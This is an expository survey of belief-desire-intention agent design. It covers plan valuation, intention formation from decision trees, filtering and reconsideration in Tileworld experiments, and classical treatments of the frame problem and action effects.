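This rule handles the office robot example. If the robot's master plan is empty, delivering the document to office 1 would add 10 to the plan's total and delivering it to office 2 would add 8, so the robot chooses office 1. Recharging adds another 5, for a total of 15. Switching to office 2 would now reduce the total to 13. The longer plan for office 2 no longer has an unfair advantage, because the robot compares complete master plans and both include recharging.

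Horty and Pollack also calculate a new option's extra cost by comparing the agent's plans with and without it. Pollock's rule makes the same comparison for uncertain benefits as well as costs, and it lets the agent drop an old plan to make room for a better one.

The rule resembles satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that an agent should accept any option whose value reaches a set threshold. Pollock points out that his agent, unlike a satisficing one, can provisionally accept any plan that is better than doing nothing, even if it falls short of such a threshold. His agent also replaces that plan when it finds a better one, whereas a satisficing agent would keep the first plan that was good enough.

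Pollock's approach does not guarantee that the agent will find the best plan. The agent keeps improving its master plan indefinitely and, when it has to act, uses the best version so far. This leaves open when the agent should stop deliberating.

Recalculating the value of a large master plan for every small change would be slow, so the approach also relies on shortcuts. Pollock lets the agent assume that a new plan adds the same value to the master plan as it would have by itself, unless the agent finds a reason to think otherwise. In the airport example, the agent would value the office meeting at $50 until she noticed that it would make her miss the van. Pollock admits that it remains to be seen whether a program can search efficiently for such interference. He also assumes that an agent's first rough plans will normally have some positive value, and that the agent can often repair a conflict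 between plans without starting again.

He had not implemented any of this, and he thought it was too early to try. His argument against looking for the best plan is more convincing than his evidence that the alternative will work. He accepted that comparing plans directly by expected value may be good enough for a simple machine such as a mail-delivery robot. It is also good enough for choosing between the bookstore and the library if nothing else depends on the trip.

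### From a decision tree to an intention

A BDI agent also has to represent the result of its deliberation as an intention. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) shows how an agent can do this after deliberating with a decision tree, a diagram that branches at each choice or chance event and has a payoff at the end of each path.

In one example, Phil is a member of the US House of Representatives. He can retire, stand for the Senate, or stand for the House again, which he is sure to win. Before choosing, he can hold an opinion poll on whether he should switch to the Senate. The probability that a majority will approve is 0.42. He values winning a Senate seat at 300, keeping his House seat at 200, and losing the Senate race at 100.

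Rao and Georgeff turn the tree into a set of possible worlds by separating what Phil controls from what he doesn't. The poll can go either way and so can the Senate race, which makes four combinations. Each becomes a world with its own probability, and inside each world the only branches left are Phil's choices. They then remove branches in two stages:

- Phil's *belief* worlds contain everything he thinks he could do, including retiring.
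- His *goal* worlds contain only the courses he considers worth pursuing, each with its payoff. Retiring is no longer there.
- His *intention* worlds contain only what he has chosen after deliberating.

Phil's intentions depend on how he weighs the options. By expected value, the Senate is better than the House if 300*p* + 100(1 − *p*) is greater than 200, where *p* is his chance of winning, so he needs a chance above 50%. In Rao and Georgeff's example, the Senate is the better choice if the poll is favourable but not otherwise, so Phil intends to hold the poll, then stand for the Senate if the majority approves and for the House if it doesn't. If a favourable poll meant, say, an 80% chance of winning, the Senate would then be worth 260 and the whole plan 0.42 × 260 + 0.58 × 200, or about 225.

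Phil could use the maximin rule instead, which selects the option with the best worst outcome. The worst result of standing for the Senate is 100, and standing for the House always gives him 200. He therefore intends to stand for the House whatever the poll shows, and holding one makes no difference.

Maximin and expected value produce different kinds of intention. With maximin, Phil prepares only for the worst outcome of each chance event, so he can settle on one course of action in advance. If he uses expected value instead, he takes all the outcomes into account, and his intention has to be conditional if his best action depends on which outcome occurs.

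In this account, Phil still weighs his options in the decision tree. Rao and Georgeff add a way to translate the result into a form that an agent can use when it reasons about its beliefs, goals and intentions together. They take the tree as given, but suggest where it could come from. If Phil intends to become rich and famous, means-end reasoning could produce the options of standing for the House or the Senate. If he had already decided to stand for the Senate, the tree would contain no branch for the House. Pollock's problem doesn't arise within the tree, because the tree contains a fixed set of plans, but the problem returns when the agent has to decide which plans to include.

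### Weighing desires by rules

Richmond Thomason starts from reasons instead of numbers. In *Desires and Defaults* (2010), he objects that conventional planners treat goals as fixed, whereas people often give up goals while they plan. For example, a traveller may list the places she would like to see on a vacation, then sensibly decide to visit fewer of them once she works out the costs and travelling time. Thomason calls her initial desires *wishes* and those that survive as practical goals *wants*.

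One approach represents both beliefs and desires as default rules, which let an agent draw a conclusion unless something conflicts with it. For example, a customer would like decaf if coffee is available. She thinks that coffee is available, that a place with coffee will also have decaf, and that she must order decaf to get it. From these rules, she can conclude that she will order decaf.

Beliefs and desires can't have equal priority in such a system. Suppose a hiker thinks it will rain and that she will get wet if it does, but she doesn't want to get wet. If she could apply the rules in any order, she might start with her desire and conclude that she will stay dry. To prevent this wishful thinking, Thomason gives beliefs priority, so an agent can't apply a desire rule if the applicable belief rules contradict its conclusion.

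This priority doesn't settle conflicts between desires. Once the hiker is wet, she would like to change into dry clothes, but she would have to walk home for them, and she doesn't want to add two hours to her walk. Thomason's rules then allow two sets of conclusions. In one she gets dry and walks the extra two hours, and in the other she stays wet and avoids the walk. Both are equally reasonable under the logic. Thomason thinks a logic should only make such choices apparent, and he mentions numerical utilities as a way to resolve them. His rules can therefore exclude impossible wishes and show the hiker her alternatives, but she still needs a way to weigh them.

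The priority also leaves some cases of wishful thinking unblocked. Suppose a customer would like decaf, knows she can have it only if it is available, and has no other beliefs about whether it is. Nothing she believes contradicts her desire, so she can conclude that she will have decaf, and therefore that it is available. Thomason takes this as a reason to combine the logic with a planner, so that an agent has to find feasible actions that would fulfil its wishes.

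## Filtering and reconsideration: when an agent should stop weighing options

Pollock's approach does not specify when an agent should stop deliberating. IRMA limits deliberation with two quick checks, the compatibility filter and the filter override, that together determine which options the agent weighs.

### Two checks on every option

The philosopher Fabrizio Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024), describes someone who has bought train tickets and booked a hotel for a trip to New York, where she plans to see a Broadway musical. One of her favourite artists then announces a concert near Washington. Going to the concert conflicts with the trip, so the compatibility filter removes it from her options. If the concert matters enough to her, the filter override restores it and she weighs it against the musical, which is *reconsideration*. If she then chooses the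 concert, she also has to cancel the hotel and sell her theatre ticket, which Cariani calls *revision*.

In IRMA, the two checks run in parallel. An option that fits the agent's plans goes to deliberation regardless of the override. A conflicting option goes to deliberation only if it meets one of the override's conditions. The agent then weighs it against the intention it conflicts with, and may still keep that intention.

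Bratman and colleagues insist that filtering must be cheap compared with deliberation, and a little arithmetic shows how cheap. Suppose that weighing an option costs *d*, running the two checks costs *f*, and a share *q* of all options still reaches deliberation. The agent then spends *f* + *qd* on an average option, instead of *d*, so the checks save effort only if

*f* < (1 − *q*)*d*

If weighing an option takes ten seconds and a fifth of the options pass the filter, filtering saves time only if checking each option takes less than eight seconds. When weighing is almost instantaneous, filtering saves almost no time, and an agent might as well weigh everything. Cariani doubts that this is normal. His examples are deciding when to change the subject of a conversation and how to finish a half-written script, where the possibilities are too open-ended for a program to go through them all.

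A complete check for conflicts would take a lot of computation, because the agent would have to determine whether any way of filling in her plans is compatible with the new option. Bratman and colleagues suggest looking only for conflicts that a program can find quickly, such as two actions that need her in different places at the same time. They accept that such a filter may be "leaky", letting through some options that do conflict with her plans, or "clogged", blocking some that don't.

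Suppose an agent plans to spend all her cash at lunch, and someone offers to sell her a book for cash that evening. A filter that compares only times and places lets the offer through, although she will have no cash left. She then deliberates about it pointlessly or, if she doesn't notice the conflict, ends up with two intentions she can't carry out together. A filter that blocks any two actions that overlap in time stops her from planning to read on the train, so she loses a good option unless the override happens to restore it.

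An agent may also have to give up an intention even when no rival option has appeared. If she learns that the bookstore has closed, she can't buy the book there, and her plan to read it has a gap again, which prompts more means-end reasoning. If the abandoned plan wasn't a means to anything else she intends, the desire behind it may lead to a new plan when an opportunity arises.

### Rosie's six repairs

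Rosie, the repair robot, first has to fix a terminal with a blank screen. She has brought a new picture tube and intends to install it. Bratman and colleagues describe six cases in which she arrives and finds a new option that conflicts with this intention. They call Rosie *cautious* if the option triggers the override and she reconsiders, and *bold* if it doesn't and she carries on.

| What Rosie finds | Does she reconsider? | What deliberation leads to, or would have led to | Does it pay? |
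|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Yes | Turning it up, which is far cheaper | Caution pays |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repairing it, which is slightly better | Caution doesn't pay |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Fitting the new tube as planned | Caution doesn't pay |
| There is a spare tube, worse than the one she brought | No | Fitting the tube she brought | Boldness pays |
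| There is a slightly better spare tube, and comparing the two is easy | No | Fitting the spare | Boldness doesn't pay |
| There is a slightly better spare tube, but comparing the two would keep her from important work | No | Fitting the spare | Boldness pays |

Rosie makes the better choice about the repairable tube but ends up worse off, because weighing repair against replacement is complicated and she could have moved on to her next job sooner by fitting the new tube. In the last case, she fits the worse of two tubes without weighing the options. Bratman and colleagues don't count this against her design, because she was right not to deliberate when the better tube would have been too small an improvement to justify the effort.

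A perfect override would make Rosie reconsider only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change. Bratman and colleagues say that no architecture can guarantee this. They add that with such an override, Rosie would hardly need to deliberate about conflicting options, since she could adopt every option that triggered it. Cariani reaches the same conclusion from the requirement that an override use little computation. To predict every result of deliberation, the override would have to take account of everything that deliberation does, which would require too much computation. An override that uses less information will sometimes be wrong.

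A designer can still choose which of the two mistakes will be more common, but reducing one increases the other. If picture tubes are very expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever there is an alternative to using one. This will save many tubes, though she will sometimes waste time on an old tube that isn't worth repairing. If one tube is much like another, she should ignore spares, though she will occasionally miss an easy improvement.

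Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust the override herself. She would make it less sensitive when she spends too long in fruitless deliberation, and more sensitive when she notices too many missed opportunities. The second adjustment is harder because a bold agent doesn't weigh the options she passes up, so she may never learn that one of them was better.

### The first Tileworld experiments

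The right sensitivity depends on how fast the world changes and how long the agent takes to think. To study this, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld in 1990, a simulated grid on which an agent pushes tiles into holes while avoiding obstacles. Each hole has one or more cells, and the agent earns a set number of points for covering them all. Holes appear and disappear during the run, so the agent may have to choose between a new hole and the one it is already working on.

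Pollack and Ringuette's agent used a version of IRMA. It could deliberate by picking the hole with the most points, or by calculating a "likely value" for each hole:

likely value = points ÷ (distance from agent to hole + twice the distance from the hole to each tile needed)

Suppose a 6-point hole with two cells is four steps away, and the nearest tiles are one and three steps from it. Its likely value is 6 ÷ (4 + 2 + 6), or 0.5. A 3-point hole with one cell is two steps away and has a tile one step from it, so its likely value is 3 ÷ (2 + 2), or 0.75. An agent that considered only points would choose the first hole, but the second is likely to give more points for the effort.

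The override simply compared the values of the two holes, and the agent reconsidered its intention if the new hole was worth more than the current one by at least a margin that the experimenters could vary. If the margin was low enough, the agent deliberated about every new hole.

This first Tileworld turned out to be a poor place to test filtering because it gave the agent very little to deliberate about, as Pollack explains in an early-1990s follow-up, *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. The agent's main goals were all to fill holes, and a hole earned the same points however the agent filled it. Pollack and Ringuette had remarked that a separate filter may be redundant when deliberation is extremely simple.

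In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld in which timing, rather than an override, determined when an agent reconsidered. Their cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick, their bold agent only after it had finished with its current hole, and a third agent after a fixed number of ticks. "Bold" and "cautious" here described an agent's permanent policy, whereas Rosie could be bold about one option and cautious about the next. Cariani reports that the bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because it wasted no time reopening decisions, and that the cautious agent did best when the world changed very fast.

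### When commitment helps most

Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, using a filter and override instead of a clock. The agent now had to maintain its fuel supply and could earn points by building stockpiles of tiles. Tiles and holes had shapes, and matching them earned more points. The agent could carry several tiles, but a heavier load used up fuel faster. These changes gave the agent more than one good way to achieve a goal, and so more to think about.

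She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before completing its current plan, while the least committed stopped to weigh every change it perceived. She measured each agent's *effectiveness*, which is its score adjusted so that runs can be compared.

The most committed agent scored higher on average at every rate of change. The gap wasn't enormous, but it was statistically significant at all rates except the slowest and the fastest. In the slowest world, scores varied widely from run to run because an agent could sometimes complete every task it met. In the fastest world, both agents did very badly.

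The benefit of commitment first grew with the rate of change and then shrank. Pollack explains this by two opposing effects. When the world changes faster, new options appear more often and leave less time to respond, so avoiding needless deliberation helps more. But an agent in a fast world completes only a small proportion of the available tasks, so each missed opportunity is more serious. The first effect grows faster at moderate rates of change, and the second at high rates.

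She also found that, beyond a certain point, making an agent more committed didn't improve its score, and making it less committed didn't lower it. A designer may therefore not need to find exactly the right level of commitment.

These results support Kinny and Georgeff's conclusion that commitment can help, but the two studies disagree about what happens at high speeds. Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agent did best there, while Pollack's never overtook the committed agent. The designs differed in several ways, but one likely reason for the disagreement is the time agents spent thinking, since Pollack deliberately gave hers more to think about.

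### An agent that chooses when to reconsider

In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), Martijn Schut and Wooldridge varied how long an agent took to plan. The agent moved around a 20-by-20 grid that it could see in full, and filled a hole by walking to it. Every hole was worth 10 points. A new one appeared every 60 to 240 time steps and lasted for 240 to 960. They varied the rate of change from 1 to 80 and made each act of planning take zero, one, two or four time steps. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps for each setting and measured effectiveness as the points earned divided by the points an agent could in principle have earned.

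Besides a bold agent and a cautious one, they tested an adaptive agent that decided at each step whether to reconsider. It used an idea from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated deliberation as one of the actions an agent can take. The value of deliberating is then the expected improvement in what the agent does next, minus the cost of the time it takes. Calculating this exactly would be slow, so the adaptive agent used a rough test. It kept its intention as long as

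distance to the intended hole < average distance to a square on the grid ÷ number of new holes

The number of new holes is the agent's estimate of how many have appeared since it last deliberated. Suppose the average distance is ten steps and two new holes have probably appeared. The right-hand side is then five. If the intended hole is three steps away, the agent keeps going. If it is eight steps away, there is a fair chance that a new hole is closer, so the agent deliberates again.

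When planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one at rates of change below about 28 and worse above that. The adaptive agent did better than both at every rate. When planning took four time steps, the cautious agent's effectiveness fell the most, because it made a new plan after every move. The adaptive agent was then about as effective as the bold one but moved much less. Schut and Wooldridge count this as a further advantage, though it is one only if moving has some drawback, and their effectiveness score doesn't penalize movement.

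The adaptive agent became less committed as the world sped up, as expected. It also became less committed as planning took longer, which is odd, since an agent has reason to plan less often when each plan takes more time. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is planning. But their test has no term for planning time, so a longer delay can only add to the number of new holes and make the agent reconsider sooner. A test that also counted the time needed to make another plan might have done better when planning was slow.

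Even with the best rule for reconsidering, a BDI agent may not be the best agent for a small problem. Simari and Parsons compared BDI agents with approximations to an optimal policy, which would specify the best action in every situation, and the approximations did better in small Tileworlds. An optimal policy becomes much harder to calculate as the world grows, so the case for filtering depends on larger problems.

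### Cariani's rule

Cariani wants an override that would work outside Tileworld. He thinks a clock is too crude because reconsideration should depend on what has changed, not on how much time has passed. An agent heading for a 7-point hole needn't think about a new 2-point hole, but might well think about a 9-point one. The agent can decide this by comparing points, but only if points are all it cares about.

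A more general override could compare how desirable the two options are overall. The trouble is that deliberation does much the same thing, so the check would cost nearly as much as the process it is supposed to save. Cariani therefore breaks desirability down into the features that contribute to it, which he calls *determinants*. In Tileworld these include a hole's points and its distance. The agent should reopen an intention if a conflicting option is much better on at least one determinant that it can assess at little or no cost:

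*dᵢ*(new option) − *dᵢ*(current intention) > *τᵢ*

Here *dᵢ* is the score on determinant *i*, where a higher score is always better, and *τᵢ* is the threshold for that determinant. Suppose an agent intends to fill a 5-point hole when a 7-point hole appears. The difference is 2 points, so the agent reconsiders if its threshold for points is below 2. Pollack and Ringuette's rule is the special case in which points are the only determinant.

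The rules give different results in a variation that Cariani describes. An agent has 99 points and wants to reach 100 as soon as possible. It is heading for a 5-point hole when a 1-point hole appears nearby. Suppose the 5-point hole is eight steps away, the 1-point hole is two steps away, and the average distance to a square on the grid is ten steps.

| Rule | What the agent checks | What it does |
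|---|---|---|
| Compare points | 1 − 5 = −4 | Keeps going, unless its threshold is below −4 |
| Follow a clock | Time since it last deliberated | Reconsiders only when the clock tells it to |
| Compare distance with the number of new holes | 8 is less than 10 ÷ 1 | Keeps going |
| Compare determinants | The new hole is six steps closer | Reconsiders if its threshold for distance is below 6 |

The third rule fails here because it depends on the number of new holes, not their locations. Cariani also objects that it ignores the holes' value, although this made no difference in Schut and Wooldridge's experiment, where every hole was worth the same. Cariani's own rule succeeds if its distance threshold is low enough. If it isn't, the designer can add "reaches 100 points" as another determinant, but she has to know in advance what will matter.

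The rule excludes anything the agent can't assess easily. If the agent can see a hole's points only from within five steps, the points of a more distant hole can't trigger the override, however high they are. Cariani accepts this, since an agent that investigated every distant hole would lose the benefit of having settled on one. He allows rough estimates if they are reliable and take very little effort. An agent could even use a simplified model of its own preferences for the override and the full model for deliberation.

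He also limits the comparison to options that answer the same question. The 7-point hole is an alternative to the 5-point hole because both answer the question of which hole to fill next. If an agent does not yet have an intention that answers the question, it has nothing to reconsider and can leave the question until ordinary deliberation reaches it.

### How the rule handles Rosie's cases

Cariani had not tested his rule in simulations, but Rosie's repairs give some idea of its strengths and weaknesses. Suppose Rosie can immediately judge how much the parts will cost, how long a repair will take and how long it will last.

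Turning up the contrast saves the price of a tube and nearly all the work, so the rule correctly makes Rosie reconsider. Repairing the old tube also saves the price of a new one. If that saving is above the threshold, she reconsiders and wastes her time, as in the original example. Her designer could prevent this by setting a high threshold for the cost of parts and a lower one for time, so that she would reconsider for the contrast knob but not for a slow repair. If tubes were very expensive, however, she would then ignore some repairs that were well worth making.

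The example of the old tube that is likely to fail again shows a weakness in the rule. Even if Rosie can see how old the tube is, the rule makes her reconsider when the saving on parts is large enough, because one big advantage is sufficient and disadvantages don't count against it. Adding more determinants makes this worse, because each gives a conflicting option another way to trigger the override without providing a way to rule it out. An agent that cares about many things will therefore tend to be cautious unless its thresholds are high.

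The rule keeps Rosie from thinking about a spare tube that is worse than her own, or only slightly better, if no single difference exceeds its threshold. Ignoring the tube is right when she has urgent work and wrong when the comparison would be easy, but the rule treats both cases alike because it doesn't depend on how much effort deliberation would take or what work it would delay. In discussing the rule based on overall desirability, Cariani mentions that a threshold could vary with the circumstances. If Rosie's thresholds were higher when other jobs were waiting, she could ignore the spare tube on a busy day and still consider it on a quiet one.

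## Act-effect inference: how an agent works out what its action changes

Before Rosie decides to fit the tube she brought, she has to work out that a new tube would restore the screen. After deciding, she has to stop counting that tube as available, or she will plan to use it again on the next terminal. Both are act-effect inferences, but they start from different premises, and she should treat their conclusions differently.

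### Prediction before a choice, update after commitment

Before a choice, the agent works out what would happen if it took an option. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, call this prediction. If the agent knows exactly how things stand and what the action does, it arrives at a single resulting situation. If it is unsure, it has to consider every situation it might be in and every result the action might have there. With probabilities, the calculation is:

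b′(s′) = Σ b(s) × p(s′/s, A)

Here b(s) is the probability the agent gives to situation s now, p(s′/s, A) is the probability that action A leads from s to s′, and b′(s′) is the probability of ending up in s′. Suppose the agent who wants a book thinks there is an 80% chance that the bookstore is open. If it is open, she has a 90% chance of getting the book, and if it is closed, she has none. Her chance of getting the book by going there is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0, or 72%. When she deliberates, she uses this figure as the probability of the outcome given the action.

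A prediction of what an action will change is conditional on the action being carried out. While two agents are still considering the green rug, they can infer that if they put it in the study, they will no longer have it. They must not remove it from their stock yet, or they would treat the rug as used when they had only considered using it. STRIPS avoids this mistake by building a new model of the world for each sequence of actions it considers. Nilsson and Fikes distinguish an operator, which changes a model during planning, from the "action routine" that makes the robot move.

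Once an agent commits to an action, it can drop the "if" from its belief about the action's effect. Walker's agents do this when they store the loss of the rug as an ordinary belief. They have to infer the loss from their intention because nobody has moved the rug, so they can't observe it.

Walker's agents always make this inference. An agent that skipped it could go wrong as follows:

1. It has the green rug, so putting the rug in the study is an option.
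2. The rug is worth 56 points, more than anything else it has, so it adopts the option.
3. It doesn't infer that the rug is now taken, so it still believes that it has the rug.
4. It turns to the living room, finds the same rug among its options and chooses it again for the same reason.

The agent has planned to put one rug in two rooms. It expects 112 points and will get 56, and it has wasted a place in the living room that a lamp could have filled. Its means-end reasoning and deliberation both worked, but they started from a false belief. With two agents, the mistake gets into the plan only if both make it, since either can reject a proposal if it remembers that the rug has been used. In the strictest version of Walker's task, one such error makes the whole plan worthless.

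An agent that can reconsider its intentions must also be able to undo any belief update that depended on them. If the agents decide to leave the study floor bare after all, the green rug is available again. An agent that stored "we no longer have the green rug" without recording that this depended on an intention could go on overlooking the rug, its most valuable piece of furniture.

### The frame problem

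An agent also has to know what its action does not change. After placing the rug, it should still believe that it has its lamp. People make this inference without noticing, but it is hard to state in logic.

*Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) gives the example of John, who wakes up and then eats breakfast. A rule that people are awake after waking up implies that John is awake before breakfast, but nothing about whether he is awake afterwards. A programmer can add a rule that eating breakfast doesn't send people to sleep, but she would then need similar rules for nearly every other combination of an event and a fact. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes called these rules frame axioms in 1969, and the *frame problem* is how to avoid writing them all.

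*SmartPM* (2018) estimates that the number of frame axioms, which state what each action leaves unchanged, is about twice the number of actions multiplied by the number of facts. The number is doubled because true facts must stay true and false facts must stay false. An agent with twelve pieces of furniture and two rooms has 24 possible actions, and there are twelve facts about which pieces it still has. It therefore needs about 576 frame axioms, although each action changes only one of the twelve facts. Hayes felt that there should be some economical way to describe only the changes, but *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* (Schubert, 1990) quotes him as saying "there doesn't seem to be any other way to do it."

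### Add and delete lists

STRIPS handles the frame problem by giving each operator two lists. The *delete list* contains facts that may no longer be true after the action, and the *add list* contains facts that the action makes true. The first operator below comes from Nilsson and Fikes, and the second applies the same format to the rug.

| | Push a box from *m* to *n* | Put the green rug in the study |
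|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The robot is at *m*, the box is at *m* | The agent has the green rug |
| Delete list | The robot is at *m*, the box is at *m* | The agent has the green rug |
| Add list | The robot is at *n*, the box is at *n* | The green rug is in the study |

Suppose the agent's model contains three facts: it has the green rug, it has the green lamp and it has the purple couch. To apply the second operator, the program checks that the first fact is there, removes it, and adds that the green rug is in the study. It leaves the other two facts unchanged because neither is on the delete list. Schubert calls this the "sleeping dog" strategy.

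The lists also prevent the agent from using the rug twice. Putting it in the living room also requires "the agent has the green rug", which is no longer in the model, so the program can't apply that operator. But if whoever wrote the earlier operator had listed the rug's new place and forgotten to delete that precondition, the agent would make the same mistake as before.

Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues point out that basic STRIPS can't represent actions with uncertain results, actions that only gather information, or two actions performed at once. For example, if a glass of water is on a table, lifting the table's left side and then its right has a different result from lifting both together, but two separate operators can describe only lifting one side after the other.

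### Successor-state axioms

In 1991, Raymond Reiter proposed a solution to the frame problem that stays within ordinary logic. For each fact, he wrote a *successor-state axiom* describing all the actions that can change it, whereas STRIPS describes each action by the facts it changes.

His axioms use the situation calculus, McCarthy and Hayes's notation for reasoning about actions, in which do(*a*, *s*) means the situation that results from doing action *a* in situation *s*. Suppose the agent can put the rug in either room and can also take it back. The axiom for having the rug is then:

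HasRug(do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ *a* = TakeBack ∨ (HasRug(*s*) ∧ *a* ≠ PutInStudy ∧ *a* ≠ PutInLivingRoom)

In words, the agent has the rug after an action if and only if the action was taking the rug back, or the agent already had the rug and the action didn't put it in either room. The table applies the axiom to four actions in a row, starting from a situation where the agent has the rug.

| Action | Did it take the rug back? | Did it already have the rug, and not place it? | Does it have the rug now? |
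|---|---|---|---|
| Put the lamp in the study | No | Yes | Yes |
| Put the rug in the study | No | No, it placed the rug | No |
| Put the couch in the living room | No | No, it didn't have the rug | No |
| Take the rug back | Yes | No, it didn't have the rug | Yes |

The first row has the same effect as a frame axiom. Nobody had to write a rule saying that placing a lamp doesn't affect the rug, because the axiom doesn't mention placing a lamp. The third row shows that the rug also stays unavailable until something makes it available again.

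An agent can also use the axiom backwards, which researchers call *regression*. Suppose it wants to know whether it will have the rug after putting the rug in the study and then the couch in the living room. Placing the couch doesn't affect whether the agent has the rug, so the answer is the same as it was before that action. The agent had just put the rug in the study, so it no longer has it. The agent can answer any question about a sequence of actions this way, replacing each question with one about an earlier situation until it can answer from what it knows about the start.

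*Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* explains how Reiter obtained such axioms. He started with the conditions under which an action makes a fact true and those under which it makes the fact false, and assumed that there were no others. The general form is:

fact after the action ↔ the action makes it true ∨ (fact before ∧ the action doesn't make it false)

The "if and only if" expresses the assumption that the axiom is complete. If a burglar takes the rug and the axiom omits burglars, the agent will wrongly infer that the rug is still there.

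The agent now needs twelve axioms about its furniture, one for each piece, instead of 576. These axioms can be long, because an axiom has to cover every action that can affect its fact, and *Situation Calculus by Term Rewriting* (2020) points out that there may be thousands. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, notes that Reiter solved the problem of representing what stays the same but not the problem of inferring it. To keep its list of furniture up to date, the agent has to apply all twelve axioms after each action, even to pieces that haven't changed, whereas STRIPS does no work on unchanged facts.

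### Why "things stay as they are" is not enough

The rule that facts stay as they are unless something changes them doesn't work as intended in logics for default reasoning, the kind that Thomason uses for beliefs and desires. Hanks and McDermott showed this with an example now known as the Yale shooting problem. Giving the agent this one general rule might seem simpler, and several researchers in the 1980s had hoped to express it in such logics.

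A person is alive at the start. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and shoots him. The agent has three pieces of information besides the fact that he is alive:

- Loading a gun makes it loaded.
- Shooting someone with a loaded gun kills him, and this is an exception to the rule that facts persist.
- Facts persist through every event unless there is an exception.

The logic then keeps exceptions to a minimum. The agent should conclude that the gun stays loaded during the wait and that the person dies. But there is another history that fits the rules:

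| | Intended history | Unintended history |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | Dead | Alive |
| Exception | Being alive doesn't persist through the shot | Being loaded doesn't persist through the wait |

Each history has one exception, and removing it would break a rule. Minimizing exceptions therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer either history, so the agent can conclude only what it already knew, that the person is either alive or dead.

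The unintended history comes from reasoning backwards. If the person is alive after the shot, the gun can't have been loaded, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. This inference would be sensible if somebody had seen him alive afterwards, but the agent has only assumed that he is alive because facts usually persist. Hanks and McDermott found the same problem in all three of the default logics they examined.

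As one repair, Yoav Shoham proposed preferring histories in which exceptions happen as late as possible. The shot comes after the wait, so this selects the intended history. But Hanks and McDermott note that if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to think the gun was no longer loaded. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues report that researchers found other examples in which preferring late changes gives the wrong answer.

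Successor-state axioms give the intended answer without counting exceptions. If the only way to unload the gun is a deliberate act of unloading, its axiom is:

Loaded(do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ *a* = Load ∨ (Loaded(*s*) ∧ *a* ≠ Unload)

Waiting is neither loading nor unloading, so the gun is still loaded when it is fired. STRIPS gives the same result because the operator for waiting has an empty delete list. Both methods work because a designer has specified what can unload a gun. The general rule failed because it allowed an unloading that nobody had described.

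In *OSCAR*, Pollock keeps the general rule but treats it as defeasible, so the agent can withdraw a conclusion when it learns something new. For example, to compare his watch with a clock tower, he has to look away from the tower, and he assumes that the clock's reading doesn't change much while he reads the watch. He argues that the frame problem is easy to solve once a designer has correctly described the *undercutting defeaters*, which are reasons not to rely on an inference even though its conclusion may still be true, but that getting these right is often the hardest part of analysing defeasible reasoning. His approach therefore still needs detailed knowledge of when persistence fails.

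### Indirect effects and unstated preconditions

Some effects follow from an action only because of how other facts are connected. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe a room with two switches, where the light is on only if both switches are up or both are down. Switch A is up, switch B is down and the room is dark. Flipping switch A has the direct effect of putting A down and the indirect effect of turning on the light. The *ramification problem* is how to let an agent infer such indirect effects without writing them into the description of every action.

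One solution is to divide facts into basic ones, such as the positions of the switches, and derived ones, such as the state of the light. The agent first updates the basic facts, then uses the rule about the switches to work out whether the light is on. Nilsson and Fikes did something similar in STRIPS, which recorded the basic facts each derived fact depended on and could no longer use the derived fact once an action deleted one of them. Such a record would also help the agents who changed their minds about the rug, since they could link the rug's unavailability to their intention. Reiter's original solution assumes there are no such standing rules, so a designer has to build the connection between the switches and the light into the light's own axiom.

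Flipping the switch also won't turn on the light if a storm has brought down the power line. No designer could list every such exception among the preconditions. This is the *qualification problem*, which Pollock's example of feeding a cat also illustrated. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues think it arises in any model of the world, because every model leaves something out.

An agent can recover from some of these omissions by checking its prediction against what it sees. It keeps the predicted situations that fit the observation and discards the rest. If it allowed for a broken bulb or a power cut, and the room stays dark, it can conclude that one of them has happened. But if it predicted only that the light would come on, none of its predicted situations fits. It then has to correct its beliefs about the starting situation or about what the switch does, and the failed prediction alone doesn't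 show which is wrong.

### Expecting an effect without intending it

A logic of intention can let an agent infer too much, for example that a dental patient who expects a filling to hurt also intends the pain. In their lecture slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) call this the "side effect or package deal problem".

The patient would act differently if he intended the pain instead of only expecting it. He would have to look for ways to bring it about, and his compatibility filter would reject an anaesthetic. If the filling turned out to be painless, he would have failed to achieve what he intended and might try again. Similarly, an agent that intended to be without its green rug would have a reason to refuse another green rug as a gift.

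Logics of intention usually represent an agent's attitudes by sets of possible worlds. The agent believes whatever is true in every world that fits his beliefs, and has as a goal whatever is true in every world he has chosen to aim for. If a dental patient aims to get a filling, chooses only from the worlds he believes possible, and fillings hurt in all of those, then he is in pain in every world he has chosen. In a simple logic of this kind, the pain is therefore one of his goals.

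Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, accept that the pain is a goal in this weak sense but deny that the patient intends it. In their account, an intention requires a *persistent goal*, one that the agent keeps at least until he believes he has achieved it or never will. Suppose the patient hears about a new anaesthetic and no longer believes the filling will hurt. He still wants the filling, but the pain is no longer in all the worlds he has chosen. He has dropped the pain as a goal without suffering it or deciding that it was impossible, so it wasn't a persistent goal.

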